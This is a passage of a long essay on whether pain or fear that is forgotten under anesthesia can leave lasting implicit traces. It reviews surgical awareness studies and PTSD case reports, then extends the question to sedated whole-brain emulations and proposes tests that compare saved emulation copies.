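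Glannon accepts that the amygdala's part of a fear memory, which may lie outside awareness, could do more harm than an explicit memory if it made someone react with fear to harmless things. The drugs that might erase it have been tested only in animals. He discusses midazolam as a way to prevent the explicit memory, but it did not reliably stop the amygdala from responding in Samuel's monkeys. A patient who received it might lose the recollection but keep the fear, and could be worse off than if she remembered. Nobody has shown that this happens to patients, but the possibility weakens the case for giving such a drug without consent.

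### Pain that patients forget

Patients often forget pain they felt before the operation started. Propofol tends to burn as it enters the vein. In *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain*, Bellouni, Clanet and colleagues (2026) recorded how 1,043 patients reacted to the injection and interviewed them the next day. About 65% had grimaced, pulled their hand away, complained or reacted in some other way, but only 10% remembered any pain.

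A spoken complaint is harder to explain as a reflex than a grimace is, yet 116 of the 130 patients who complained aloud remembered no pain the next day. Those who complained were about as likely to remember pain (11%) as the others (10%). Bellouni and colleagues suggest that recall may matter more to patients than the pain itself, which is plausible for a few seconds of burning but much less so for an incision.

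During surgery, a muscle relaxant normally prevents any complaint. The isolated forearm technique gets around this by keeping the relaxant out of one hand. The protocol by Sanders and colleagues sets out a modern version:

1. The patient receives the anesthetic until BIS is between 40 and 50.
2. Staff inflate a cuff around one forearm to well above the patient's blood pressure, which stops blood from reaching the hand.
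3. They inject the muscle relaxant. It paralyzes the rest of the body, and a nerve stimulator shows whether the hand can still move.
4. An anesthesiologist puts in the breathing tube, which is one of the most strongly stimulating moments of any anesthetic.
5. Within ten seconds, a researcher addresses the patient by name and asks her to squeeze the researcher's hand. Further commands ask her to squeeze twice if she is in pain, and to squeeze twice if she is okay.
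6. The researcher also says something that calls for no response, such as "birds fly north", and asks her to squeeze if fish swim in the sea or if stones float on water.
7. Staff rate each response as definite, indeterminate or absent, and reviewers who don't know which treatment the patient received check the video.

Two international studies give the best recent figures on how often patients respond to commands in the minutes after intubation. In one, *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues tested 260 adults at six sites. Twelve (4.6%) responded to a command, and five of the 12 signaled pain. None of the 253 patients questioned afterwards recalled anything from the operation.

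The responders were younger than the others (average age 39, against 51), so a second study concentrated on patients aged 18 to 40. It covered 338 people at ten hospitals, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022). Thirty-seven (11%) responded, and nearly half of those also signaled pain, according to Medical Xpress' *During general anesthesia, one in ten people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). Nobody remembered the commands, although one patient clearly recalled the surgery. Women responded more often than men (13% against 6%, an odds ratio of 2.7), but the press release overstates the difference by saying they were three times as likely to respond. Patients who received anesthetic continuously until intubation responded less often.

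Older studies found much higher response rates. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a 2026 review, cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point. Many of these studies repeated commands throughout the operation, and some used light anesthetics that are no longer common. Depth of anesthesia also affects how many responders remember. Among the outpatients whom Kerssens kept at a BIS of 60–70, about two-thirds responded, and about a quarter of those later remembered doing so.

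In the 2017 study, five of 260 patients (1.9%) signaled pain just after intubation, about 15 times the rate at which patients in Sebel's study remembered being awake. With only five cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 4.4%, but even 0.6% is several times the rate of recall.

### What a squeezed hand shows

A squeeze on command suggests that the patient heard and understood the words. To check this, researchers also say sentences that contain no command. In the study of young adults, 13 patients squeezed after a command but not after a nonsense sentence, and four did the reverse, a difference that is only just significant (p = 0.049). The remaining responders, at least 20 of the 37, presumably squeezed after both. Some may have been moving for reasons unrelated to the words. Others may have been groggy and, having agreed to squeeze when spoken to, squeezed whatever the researcher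 said.

Patients are less likely to answer the pain question by accident, because it calls for two squeezes. A patient who keeps squeezing would still appear to be in pain, but would also appear to be okay, since the protocol uses the same signal for both. Two squeezes for pain and none for "okay" would be good evidence that something hurt, but would not show how much it hurt, how long it went on, or how much the patient minded.

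Anesthesiologists disagree about how awake the responders are. Wang, Deeprose and colleagues (2013), in *Psychology in the operating theatre*, regard the technique as a direct measure of consciousness. Pandit is more skeptical, noting that responders rarely move the free hand on their own, even though it is the only part of the body they could use to call for help. By contrast, patients given no muscle relaxant may jerk or grimace when the surgeon cuts, but in two studies with 300 such patients, nobody moved on command. Pandit therefore thinks that responders are in an unusual state that falls short of full awareness.

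One would certainly expect a patient in agony to wave her free hand, so the lack of spontaneous movement is a reason to doubt that most responders are in agony. It is a weaker reason to doubt those who report pain when asked. A patient in agony might also keep still because she may not know that the hand still works, and she has agreed to wait for instructions. Pandit also accepts that the frequent commands leave little time for other movements.

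Pandit's theory implies that ordinary patients who wake may be more distressed than the responders in these studies. He suggests that when the brain sends a command to move, it keeps a copy and compares it with feedback from the body. If the whole body is paralyzed, the expected feedback never arrives, and the mismatch rouses the brain further. Someone who can squeeze a hand gets some of that feedback and stays calmer. He also says that responders show no anxiety later, but he cites no study that followed them up.

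A patient who doesn't move their hand on command may still be distressed. Consciousness, awareness of the surroundings and the ability to respond don't always occur together, especially under ketamine, and a patient absorbed in a frightening hallucination might not respond to a command.

### The man buried in sand

The most detailed case of lasting symptoms without recall followed an accident rather than anesthesia. *Implicit Memory in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder With Amnesia for the Traumatic Event*, a 1998 case report, describes a healthy 53-year-old construction worker who was buried under 5.5 meters of sand. Rescuers took 15 minutes to uncover him, and the lack of oxygen left him in a coma for two days. He never remembered the accident or the two weeks after it.

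He nevertheless had the symptoms of PTSD. He had nightmares every night about being buried. During the day he feared that the earth would open up and swallow him, and he avoided construction sites, driving and walking outside his home. After 31 years in construction, he could no longer work. Three psychotherapists treated him over four years and assumed that he was repressing the memory. They interviewed him under the sedative amobarbital and took him back to the site, but he recalled nothing and got no better. He believed he had an undiscovered physical illness.

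The title of the report attributes his symptoms to implicit memory. Fragments of explicit memory are an unlikely alternative, because four years of determined efforts failed to turn up any. A much stronger alternative is that he learned afterwards that he had nearly suffocated under the sand, and this knowledge could have supplied the content of his nightmares without any memory trace of the event. The diagnosis also rested partly on an assumption, since it counted his "presumed terror" under the sand as the fearful reaction that the criteria then required, although nobody knows how long he was conscious.

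Brain injury probably played a part too. His scans were normal, but a CT scan can miss damage from lack of oxygen. He had mild problems with attention, memory and language, and his wife said that he was not the man he had been. An injury like this would explain the amnesia and could explain much of the anxiety and depression. Losing his work and his health could also have kept him anxious for years. But neither the injury nor these losses would explain why he was afraid of the ground in particular.

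His fears could therefore have come from a memory trace of the burial or from what people told him about it. Evidence for a trace would have been a reaction to some detail he had never heard about, such as panic at the noise of a machine that witnesses remembered running at the time. His recorded symptoms include nothing like that. The case is good evidence that someone can have severe, specific fears about an event he can't recall, but weak evidence that the event itself caused them.

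### Patients who cannot name the source of their fear

The closest cases from surgery come from Michael Wang, a clinical psychologist who worked on the National Audit Project. Wang and colleagues describe patients who developed psychological disorders after seemingly uneventful operations that they did not remember. Later checks of their anesthetic records often found signs that the anesthetic had been inadequate. Wang and colleagues think the patients probably had implicit memories of the surgery. Jones and Wang reported in 2004 that awareness can also lead to complex phobias whose content has no obvious connection with the operation.

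These cases resemble Anne-Marie Aaen's experience in the weeks before her memories returned, which suggests a rival explanation. Some of Wang's patients may have had fragments of explicit memory that they did not recognize as memories of surgery, or that had not yet surfaced when he saw them. Learning about the event afterwards can't explain how the fear began in a patient who thought her operation had gone well, but it could change how she understands the fear. A patient who hears that her anesthetic was too light may start to connect an old anxiety with the operation and look for signs that support the link.

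Brain injury is a less likely explanation here than for the man in the sand, since most patients don't lose their oxygen supply during surgery. The effects of the illness and the hospital stay are harder to rule out, because people become anxious after operations for many reasons. The signs of light anesthesia in the records are weaker evidence than they seem. Investigators looked at the records because the patient was unwell, and nobody can tell how unusual those signs were without the records of similar patients who were fine.

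Coincidence alone could produce many such cases. Wang and colleagues put the number of anesthetics in the UK at about 2.9 million a year. If 5% of these patients woke during anesthesia and forgot it, and 1% developed a new anxiety disorder over the following year for unrelated reasons, about 1,450 patients a year would have both. A psychologist known for treating awareness would probably meet some of them.

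A phobia is particularly hard to trace to an operation when what the patient fears doesn't match anything that happened during it. A match would be more persuasive, especially if the patient could not have known about the matching detail. P.K.'s fear of blue scrubs did match her operation, but she remembered the operation.

### Symptoms without recall

Some patients who deny any awareness during surgery have symptoms of PTSD afterward, including 16% of Whitlock's comparison group. Forgotten distress might explain these figures, but they are consistent with almost any view of whether such distress can do lasting harm.

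Suppose that 5% of the comparison patients had woken and forgotten it. If this did them no harm, 16% of them would have symptoms, like everyone else. If it did so much harm that half of them had symptoms, the rate among the patients who never woke would have to be about 14% for the total to stay at 16%. Whitlock's figures can't be used to tell these cases apart, because nobody recorded which comparison patients had been awake.

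Lasting distress after intensive care can have many causes other than implicit memory. *Hospital Memories and Six-Month Psychological Outcome* followed 149 patients with severe COVID-19, and 69% of them had delusional memories, meaning memories of things that never happened. Such a patient may remember no real events and still be distressed by a detailed false memory. Patients who could not remember the days before intensive care had more anxiety, depression and PTSD six months later. The sickest patients may have been the most likely both to lose their memories and to fare badly, so this finding is not clear evidence of implicit memory.

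Knowing what happened may even protect people. *The effect of nurse-initiated diary intervention on posttraumatic stress disorder* reports a small trial in which 28 intensive care patients had a diary of their stay and 28 did not. After discharge, five in the diary group said they felt frightened for no reason, compared with 13 in the other group. The diary group also reported clearer memories, though some of these may have come from the diary. If the result holds up, it counts against the idea that learning about a frightening event usually causes the fear, and against Glannon's confidence that a patient is better off without the memory.

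### The case that harm is unproven

Several of the researchers who did most to show that implicit memory exists after anesthesia do not claim that it harms patients. Jackie Andrade, who ran the "tractor" experiments with Catherine Deeprose, then wrote the relevant chapter of the National Audit Project with Pandit and Wang. The chapter treats the harm as unknown, and its chart of possible outcomes allows for harm from implicit memory both in patients who wake and forget and in patients whose anesthetic was adequate throughout. Wang, Deeprose, Andrade and Russell likewise conclude that the effects of implicit memory on well-being "are not well understood", even though Wang had collected the cases that suggest harm.

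Their caution is reasonable, because priming is a slight effect, far less serious than a phobia. Wang and colleagues worry more about emotional remarks, such as a surgeon saying that the patient has a poor prognosis. Such a remark could upset a patient who doesn't wake only if the brain processed its meaning, and in 2013 nobody had shown that this could happen under adequate anesthesia. The recent recordings from the hippocampus suggest that some processing of meaning continues, but they don't suggest that any of it has a lasting effect.

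Wang and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment as evidence that implicit memory can affect behavior. In that experiment, people who had worked with words about old age walked away more slowly. This is weak support, because the effect disappeared when Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 and timed the walkers automatically.

The argument from priming does not cover learned fear, however. Waking in pain and forgetting it is very different from being played the word "tractor" while unconscious, and the animal experiments on conditioning suggest that learned fear can persist despite drugs that impair other kinds of memory. Lasting harm in patients who wake in pain and forget is "not established" mostly because nobody has looked for it. Research still tends to define the problem by what patients remember. *Bridging neural circuits and clinical outcomes* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026),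 for example, attributes the lasting psychological effects to awareness with explicit recall.

### Traces without distress, and distress without traces

Even a perfect test for memory traces would not show whether a patient had suffered. If a patient sleeps soundly while someone plays her the word "tractor", and she says "tractor" the next day, she has a trace but has suffered nothing. One of Bellouni's patients, who says that the injection burns and the next day remembers no pain, was in pain and may have kept no trace of it.

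The second patient's pain did not depend on its leaving a trace, though she may have one that nobody has tested for, such as a slight unease about needles. If she had died during the operation, before any trace could affect her later life, the injection would have hurt just as much.

A new fear of operating-room sounds is better evidence of distress during surgery than completing a word stem with a word played during the operation, because such fears usually come from frightening experiences. How much better depends on whether people can also learn fear while completely unconscious. If they can do so easily, a patient who never felt the surgeon's cuts might still panic later at a beep that accompanied them, and so be harmed without having been distressed during surgery.

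### A study that could decide it

To find out whether forgotten distress causes harm later, researchers would need to record responses during surgery and then follow the patients who remember nothing. They could use the isolated forearm technique on several hundred people and compare those who squeezed with those who did not. Assessors who did not know who had squeezed would measure symptoms of PTSD, avoidance of doctors, and bodily reactions to sounds from the operation, at intervals over six months or more. They would have to ask about recall each time, because some patients remember only later.

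Researchers would also need to measure anxiety before surgery. Responders are younger and more often female, and younger patients and women may differ from other patients in their risk of anxiety regardless of what happens in the operating room. Comparing responders who signaled pain with those who did not would help separate the effects of distress from those of wakefulness alone.

If 16% of non-responders and 30% of responders had symptoms, the study would need about 73 responders to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the response rate for young adults, that means roughly 660 patients, twice as many as in the 2022 study. If only 23% of responders had symptoms, the study would need about 2,400 patients.

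A randomized trial would be more convincing but much harder. Researchers could assign some patients to continuous anesthetic before intubation, which seems to prevent many of the responses, and see whether fewer of them developed symptoms. But if the anesthetic lowered the response rate from 14% to 7%, and waking raised a patient's risk of symptoms from 16% to 30%, the symptom rates in the two groups would differ by only one percentage point. Detecting that difference would take more than 20,000 patients in each group.

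No published study comes very close to testing whether distress that is never recalled can do lasting harm. The protocol by Sanders and colleagues uses the right method for detecting responses, and a researcher says words such as "table" and "hat" after some of the commands. But it is a pilot with 52 patients, it excludes some people with a history of psychological illness, and it ends after seven days with questions about recall and satisfaction. Sanders and colleagues write that awareness and implicit memory are linked to PTSD, but two of the three studies they cite for this, by Sandin and by Osterman, concern people who remembered being awake.

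*Psychological Effect of Explicit Recall After Sedation (PEERS)*, a Canadian study that finished in March 2024, enrolled 2,500 patients. That would be enough, but as its title indicates, the study is about patients who remember. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (2025) tests for memories that patients can't report. Researchers present images and fruit names while the patient's body is cooled and the circulation is stopped, and later ask which images the patient prefers and which fruits come to mind. None of these items is frightening, so the method can't detect learned fear. The question about fruits also asks patients to think about their time unconscious, so it isn't a purely indirect test.

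The easiest first step may be to follow up Bellouni's patients in Brussels. Of those who remembered no pain from the injection, 607 had reacted to it and 334 had not. The researchers could telephone both groups and ask how they feel about needles and about having another anesthetic. If the patients who had reacted were more afraid, that would be the first direct sign in a large group of patients that pain they can't recall had affected them. Finding no difference would not be very reassuring, because a few seconds of burning is mild compared with waking up paralyzed.

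## Whether a sedated emulation could keep traces it does not report

Researchers could run a whole-brain emulation from the same starting point as often as they like, so they could compare a run that includes a moment of pain with one that doesn't. They can't make this comparison in a surgical patient. Before running the experiment, they would have to decide how to treat the emulation.

### Sandberg's principle of analogy

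In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), the philosopher Anders Sandberg proposed a principle of analogy for virtual animals. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he recommends assuming that an emulation might think and feel whatever the original can, and treating it accordingly. Under this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Sandberg meant this as a precaution. He told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, and that there is no easy way to prove it.

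Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* quotes him as saying that the principle applies "absent countervailing evidence". His simplest example of such evidence was electrical activity in the emulation that looked nothing like the real animal's.

Sandberg also suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers, an idea he had already raised in a talk covered by Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* Virtual painkillers could work much better than real ones, because a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain.

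The principle of analogy implies that we should compare a sedated emulation with a sedated animal, and sedated animals sometimes learn to fear a sound or a place. Because sedation makes the emulation unresponsive, its silence is not good evidence that it has learned nothing.

The principle and the virtual painkillers are Sandberg's published ideas. The argument below is an inference from them and from the experiments on anesthetized people and animals. The comparison of sedation methods, the toy example and the proposed test are also inferences, and nobody has yet built an emulation that could confirm them.

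### The argument

1. The emulation models synaptic plasticity.
2. Its sedation suppresses responses and reports but not all plasticity.
3. Unpleasant input still reaches the circuits that handle emotion.
4. The changes this causes persist after the sedation ends.
5. They alter how the emulation later feels or behaves.
6. The emulation cannot report them.

If all six claims are true, an unpleasant event has left the emulation with something like an implicit memory. The argument does not assume that the emulation was conscious of the event, so whether there was any distress is a separate question.

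The argument has six steps and fails if any of them is false. If each step were 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be about 26% likely. Even a 26% chance that an emulation could keep traces it does not report would matter to someone relying on sedation as a safeguard.

### Do any emulations learn?

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match what a brain does, while an emulation has to do it through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would have the actual memory, or could truthfully report having none.

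The best-known attempt at brain emulation so far is of a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, based on a map of a real fly's brain. The model neurons are very simple. Each adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals between the brain and a simulated body. The fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and eats.

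The company's co-founder Michael Andregg (2026) writes in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the model has no plasticity rules and so cannot form long-term memories. The strength of each connection depends on the number of synapses in the map and stays the same whatever happens to the fly.

The maps have improved since then. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, and hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code and found that most of these demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber fly had trained it on a single track, and it could not play others. Mineault adds that people are experimenting with more realistic learning, but in December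 an investment blog, Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), still described plasticity as the missing piece.

It is debatable whether the Eon fly is an emulation. Philip Shiu, who leads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly". In the same article, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that a random network connected to the same body might also make it walk. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues connected a map of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The result walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. Lifelike behavior is therefore weak evidence that a model works like the animal it copies.

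Other animals don't offer a better example. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) notes that researchers have only recently begun to simulate the entire 302-neuron nervous system of a nematode worm, and that the results are imperfect and cover few behaviors. The largest human brain map that shows individual synapses covers about a cubic millimeter of cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

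The first step of the argument is therefore false for the Eon fly, and there is no good example of a whole-brain emulation for which it is true. It is still a reasonable assumption about future emulations, because a human emulation without plasticity could not remember yesterday's conversation, and that would remove most of the reasons for building one. Zanichelli and colleagues include plasticity among the features they use to judge how complete an emulation is. Their scale runs from fixed connections, through short-term changes, to connections that grow and disappear as they do in a living brain.

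### Four ways to sedate an emulation

Researchers could make an emulation unresponsive in at least four ways, with very different effects on memory.

| Method | What the researchers change | Plasticity that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Modeled drug action | Receptors, in the way a real drug would | Some, depending on the drug and dose |
| Damped activity | The strength of all signals in the brain | Hard to predict |
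| Blocked output | The links from the brain to the body or voice | All of it |
| Full pause | Nothing; they stop running the software | None |

Modeling the drug would copy its weaknesses along with its benefits. If a monkey can still learn to expect a foul smell under midazolam, a faithful emulation of that monkey under faithfully modeled midazolam should learn to expect it too. The animal experiments therefore apply most directly to sedation by modeling the drug.

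It is also the hardest method to get right. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that nearly all existing maps were made with electron microscopes, which show little about which receptors each synapse has. Without knowing where the benzodiazepine receptors are, a programmer can't model what a benzodiazepine would do. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as norepinephrine that adjust how whole circuits behave. Dexmedetomidine sedates by reducing the release of norepinephrine, so it would do nothing to an emulation that had none. Such an emulation might also form weaker traces than a real brain, since epinephrine strengthened fear learning in several of the rat experiments.

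An emulation could pass every test of normal behavior and still respond to drugs incorrectly. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes judging emulations by how well they perform a wide range of skills. It acknowledges that some biological processes have effects that are very hard to detect in behavior without a specific test. Sedation would need its own test, such as comparing the emulation's activity under a modeled drug with recordings from real brains under the same drug.

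Damping is simpler, because the programmer scales down every signal. But neurons with a firing threshold don't respond in proportion. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10 units, and the programmer halves every signal. An input of 24 becomes 12 and still makes the neuron fire, while an input of 15 becomes 7.5 and does not. Strong signals, such as those from an injury, would therefore be more likely than weak ones to make neurons fire. Some learning rules also weaken a connection when activity is low, so an event during damping could leave a trace by weakening connections that it would have strengthened in an awake brain.

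Blocking an emulation's output is equivalent to giving a patient a muscle relaxant without an anesthetic. In the Eon fly, a small set of neurons carries commands from the brain to the body. If someone disconnected them, the fly would stand still while its brain went on responding to whatever it tasted. Researchers could do this to an emulation accidentally, for example by running a human brain with no body or voice and mistaking its silence for sleep. But the emulation could describe what had happened once they connected a voice, so blocking the output does not by itself leave traces that the emulation can't report.

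A full pause prevents both experience and memory. When the software resumes, every connection is unchanged. Pausing is the right choice for moving an emulation between computers or repairing its surroundings, but not for an experiment.

Programmers could design a sedative that stops plasticity completely instead of copying the flaws of real drugs, and then the argument would fail at its second step. But researchers testing a treatment for brain injury would want the sedated emulation to respond as a sedated patient would, including in its plasticity. And researchers who chose a sedative only because it kept the emulation quiet would not know how much plasticity remained.

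### Unpleasant input

The evidence that unpleasant signals still reach the brain under sedation comes mostly from Samuel's study of sedated monkeys, whose amygdala neurons responded to a foul smell. Under a full surgical dose, the signals might be weaker or might not reach these circuits in a usable form.

Software also allows virtual painkillers, which could stop pain signals at the source. For many experiments they would be a better safeguard than sedation. They wouldn't help when researchers want to study pain itself, however, and pain is not the only source of distress, as the patients who woke paralyzed show. An emulation that received no signals from its emulated lungs might feel that it was suffocating even if its pain signals were removed.

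Researchers can show that a signal reaches an emulation more easily than they can tell what it means to the emulation. For example, Eon's programmers can activate the model counterparts of the neurons a fly uses to detect bitter tastes. Flies avoid bitter food, but nobody knows whether anything in the model corresponds to disliking it.

### How long a change would last

Changes in living synapses often fade unless the brain consolidates them, and Katlowitz and colleagues suggested that anesthetics may prevent this consolidation. If an emulation copied this process faithfully, a trace might disappear before the sedation wore off.

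In an emulation, though, a change lasts only as long as the programmed rules allow. If the programmers include only short-term plasticity, the change will soon fade. If they include a rule that strengthens connections but leave out the processes that weaken them, a trace could last longer than it would in any living brain. No time passes for an emulation in storage, so if researchers save it a few seconds after an unpleasant event and reload it years later, even a very brief change will still be present. They could also remove the trace by restoring a state saved before the event.

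The precision of the stored numbers also matters. Linssen and Koene note that some brain models store values with 8 bits or fewer to save memory and power, and a small enough change could be lost in rounding.

### Later effects

In an emulation with tens of millions of connections, even a slight change to a few of them would almost certainly affect later activity. If one neuron fires a millisecond earlier than it would have, others may fire earlier too, and eventually the activity of the whole network may be different. But a cough from someone in the room could do the same, so the argument depends on an effect related to the unpleasant event, such as avoiding a sound that came with it.

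The animal experiments make such an effect plausible. Rats under light isoflurane learned to fear a tone, and rats exposed to an odor under propofol later had trouble learning that odor. The second result suggests that the effect could go unnoticed in ordinary behavior until the emulation tries to learn something. No comparable effect has been demonstrated in people under general anesthesia, so the evidence is weaker for a human emulation than for a rat emulation.

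### What an emulation could report

Sandberg told Live Science that finding out whether software can suffer may require a human emulation whom we can ask, "Do you feel conscious? And are you in pain?" Asking is a sensible start with an emulation that is awake. If we ask after sedation whether it was in pain, a sincere "no" might mean only that it has no explicit memory of pain. The answer could also change later, as it did for the Swedish patients with delayed recall.

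An emulated mouse can't report anything, sedated or not, so we can't infer what kind of memory it has from its lack of report. The closest animal equivalent of an unreported trace would be one that the usual tests of behavior don't detect. Similarly, Chomanski (2022) argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that human emulations might be able to hire someone to look after their interests, but emulated animals could neither make contracts nor complain.

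However, researchers might be able to detect a trace that an emulation does not report. They can't inspect every synapse in a patient's brain before and after surgery, but they could do so in an emulation because it is software.

### A toy example

An invented model with a single connection shows how an emulation could avoid something without being able to report why. The connection links a tone to a foul smell. Its strength starts at 0 and can't exceed 1. When the emulation is awake, each pairing of the tone and the smell closes 10% of the remaining gap to 1. Sedation reduces plasticity to 30% of normal, so each pairing then closes only 3% of the gap. After *n* pairings:

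Awake strength = 1 − 0.90ⁿ

Sedated strength = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

Suppose the emulation avoids the tone once the strength reaches 0.25, and can report the link between the tone and the smell once the strength reaches 0.60.

| Pairings | Awake | Sedated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The awake emulation avoids the tone after three pairings and can explain why after nine. The sedated one starts avoiding it after the tenth pairing. After 12 pairings it can't report the link, and would need 31 to do so.

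With these thresholds, 12 pairings produce avoidance without a report whenever plasticity is between about 24% and 73% of normal. Below that range there can still be a trace. At 20% plasticity, the strength after 12 pairings is 0.22, which is too low to produce avoidance or a report. But if the emulation is later exposed to the tone and the smell together while awake, it will start avoiding the tone after one pairing instead of three. Psychologists call this effect "savings in relearning".

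Rounding could prevent the trace. If the software stored the connection's strength with 4 bits, the strength could take only 16 values, about 0.067 apart. The first sedated pairing adds 0.03, which is less than half a step, so the software would round the result back to 0, and the same would happen at every later pairing. With 8 bits the steps are about 0.004, small enough for the connection to strengthen.

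The example shows that the six claims are consistent with one another, but not that they are likely to be true, because the result depends on setting the threshold for reporting higher than the one for avoidance. If the thresholds were reversed, the emulation could report the link before it avoided the tone. Real brains also rely on different structures for fear and for recollection, so whether a real emulation resembled the example would depend on how much its sedation affected each.

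### Comparing stored states

Linssen and Koene point out that simulation software lets its users read out the state of the system. Researchers could save two copies of an emulation, one that had met a foul smell under sedation and one that had not, and subtract one set of connection strengths from the other. If both copies had started from the same file and received the same random numbers, any difference between them would come from the smell. (On some computers, tiny rounding differences also creep in when many processors share the work, so it would be wise to run two identical copies without the smell and check that they match.)

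This would be a far more sensitive test than asking someone to complete "tra-", but a list of changed connections wouldn't show what caused each change. If 4,000 connections differ, some may have changed because the emulation detected a smell, whether pleasant or not, and others because it breathed differently for a minute. A harmless word would change some connections too, and the number of changes doesn't measure how bad the event was.

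Researchers could copy the 4,000 altered strengths into an emulation that was never exposed to the smell and see whether it then avoided the tone. They could also undo the changes in the exposed copy and see whether it stopped avoiding the tone. If both happened, that would show that the changes caused the avoidance.

The same procedure shows why a stored state isn't enough to determine whether there was any distress. After the transfer, the two copies could have identical connections even though only one had gone through the pairings, and no one could tell from the files which one it was.

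### Switching plasticity off

Researchers could also fix every connection in place while the emulation runs. That would rule out traces in the connections, but it would not rule out distress. The emulation would still process what is happening to it from moment to moment, so if it can suffer at all, it might suffer for an hour without any connection changing.

The Eon fly is permanently in this condition. Andregg takes seriously the possibility that it has experiences and says the company is trying to give it a rich environment. Mineault says virtual fly brains are not conscious. The current models are weak, which favors Mineault's view, though nobody has a test that could settle the question. If the fly does have experiences, the concern is what it experiences now rather than what it might remember.

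With plasticity switched off, an emulation would still have even the brief memory that dread requires, because a brain can hold information for a few seconds in the activity of its neurons, without changing any connections. For the same reason, the emulation could still be agitated when the experiment ends, until the activity settles or the researchers reset it.

A laboratory could easily misuse the ability to switch plasticity off. If its only safety check compared the emulation's connections before and after an experiment, any experiment run with plasticity off would pass, however badly the emulation fared during it.

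### A test with copies

To test the argument, researchers would need an emulation that learns, and would first have to show that it responds to sedatives much as the original brain does. They could then make five copies from one saved state and treat them differently.

| Copy | Treatment | Plasticity | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Sedated; 12 tones, each followed by a foul smell | On | Could learn to fear the tone |
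| Separated | Sedated; the same tones and smells at unrelated times | On | Shows whether the smell alone makes it jumpy |
| Tone only | Sedated; 12 tones | On | Provides the baseline |
| Fixed | Sedated; 12 tones, each followed by the smell | Off | Shows whether later effects depend on plasticity |
| Awake | Not sedated; 12 tones, each followed by the smell | On | Shows whether the tests can detect learned fear |

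After the sedation ends, the researchers would save all five copies again and run each test on a fresh duplicate. This would avoid the carryover problem in Kihlstrom's experiment, because no test could affect another.

In the first, indirect test, each copy of the emulation would hear the old tone and a new one while the researchers measured its startle, breathing and heart rate, or the commands its brain sends to control them. A stronger reaction to the old tone in the paired copy than in the separated copy would be good evidence that the paired copy had learned to connect the tone with the smell. The measurements should come from parts of the model that copy real biology. In Eon's fly, the programs that move the legs learned to walk by imitating real flies. If a program like that kept learning during the test, it could store the memory instead of the emulated brain.

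The second test would look for savings, meaning faster relearning. Researchers could pair the tone with the smell again, this time with every copy awake, and count the pairings each needs before it avoids the tone. A kinder version would pair the tone with something pleasant. If the paired copy already associated the tone with something unpleasant, it should take longer to learn the new association. In either version, unusually slow or fast learning would be evidence of a trace.

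The third test, for human emulations only, would check whether repeated questioning brings memories back. One duplicate would answer the standard interview questions about what it remembers on the first day, after a few days and after two weeks. Another would answer them only at two weeks. If the second duplicate remembered as much as the first, time alone would have brought the memory back, without repeated questioning. Ars Technica mentions that emulations could run a million times faster than living brains, and at that speed the researchers would wait 1.2 seconds for the two weeks to pass.

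The strongest support for the argument would be a paired copy that reacts to the tone more than the separated, tone-only and fixed copies do, but still reports nothing after two weeks. If the paired copy remembered the smell after a week, it would have delayed recall. If its connections had changed but it performed no differently on any test, it would have a trace with no known effect. If the awake copy didn't learn to fear the tone, the tests would be too insensitive for a negative result in the sedated copies to count as evidence against a trace.

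Running more copies could make the result more reliable only if the researchers varied the random numbers, the starting moment or the surroundings, because identical copies given identical input would all give the same answer. Even then, they would have studied only one brain. A finding about one person's emulation might not hold for another's, just as only some patients who wake during surgery are distressed by it.

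### What the test might cost the copies

The principle of analogy implies that each copy could matter as much as the original. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) summarizes a talk in which Sandberg argued that an experiment too painful for an animal may also be too painful for its emulation.

Suppose the researchers use 20 variations of the starting conditions. In each variation, four of the five copies are exposed to the smell, which makes 80 unpleasant sessions. Each of the 100 saved copies then takes three tests, for 300 further runs. Without saving and duplicating, each test would need its own exposure, for a total of 240 unpleasant sessions. But if a paired copy comes out of sedation afraid, its three duplicates will all be afraid. Philosophers disagree about whether two identical runs of a mind contain two experiences or one, so it isn't clear how to count the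 harm.

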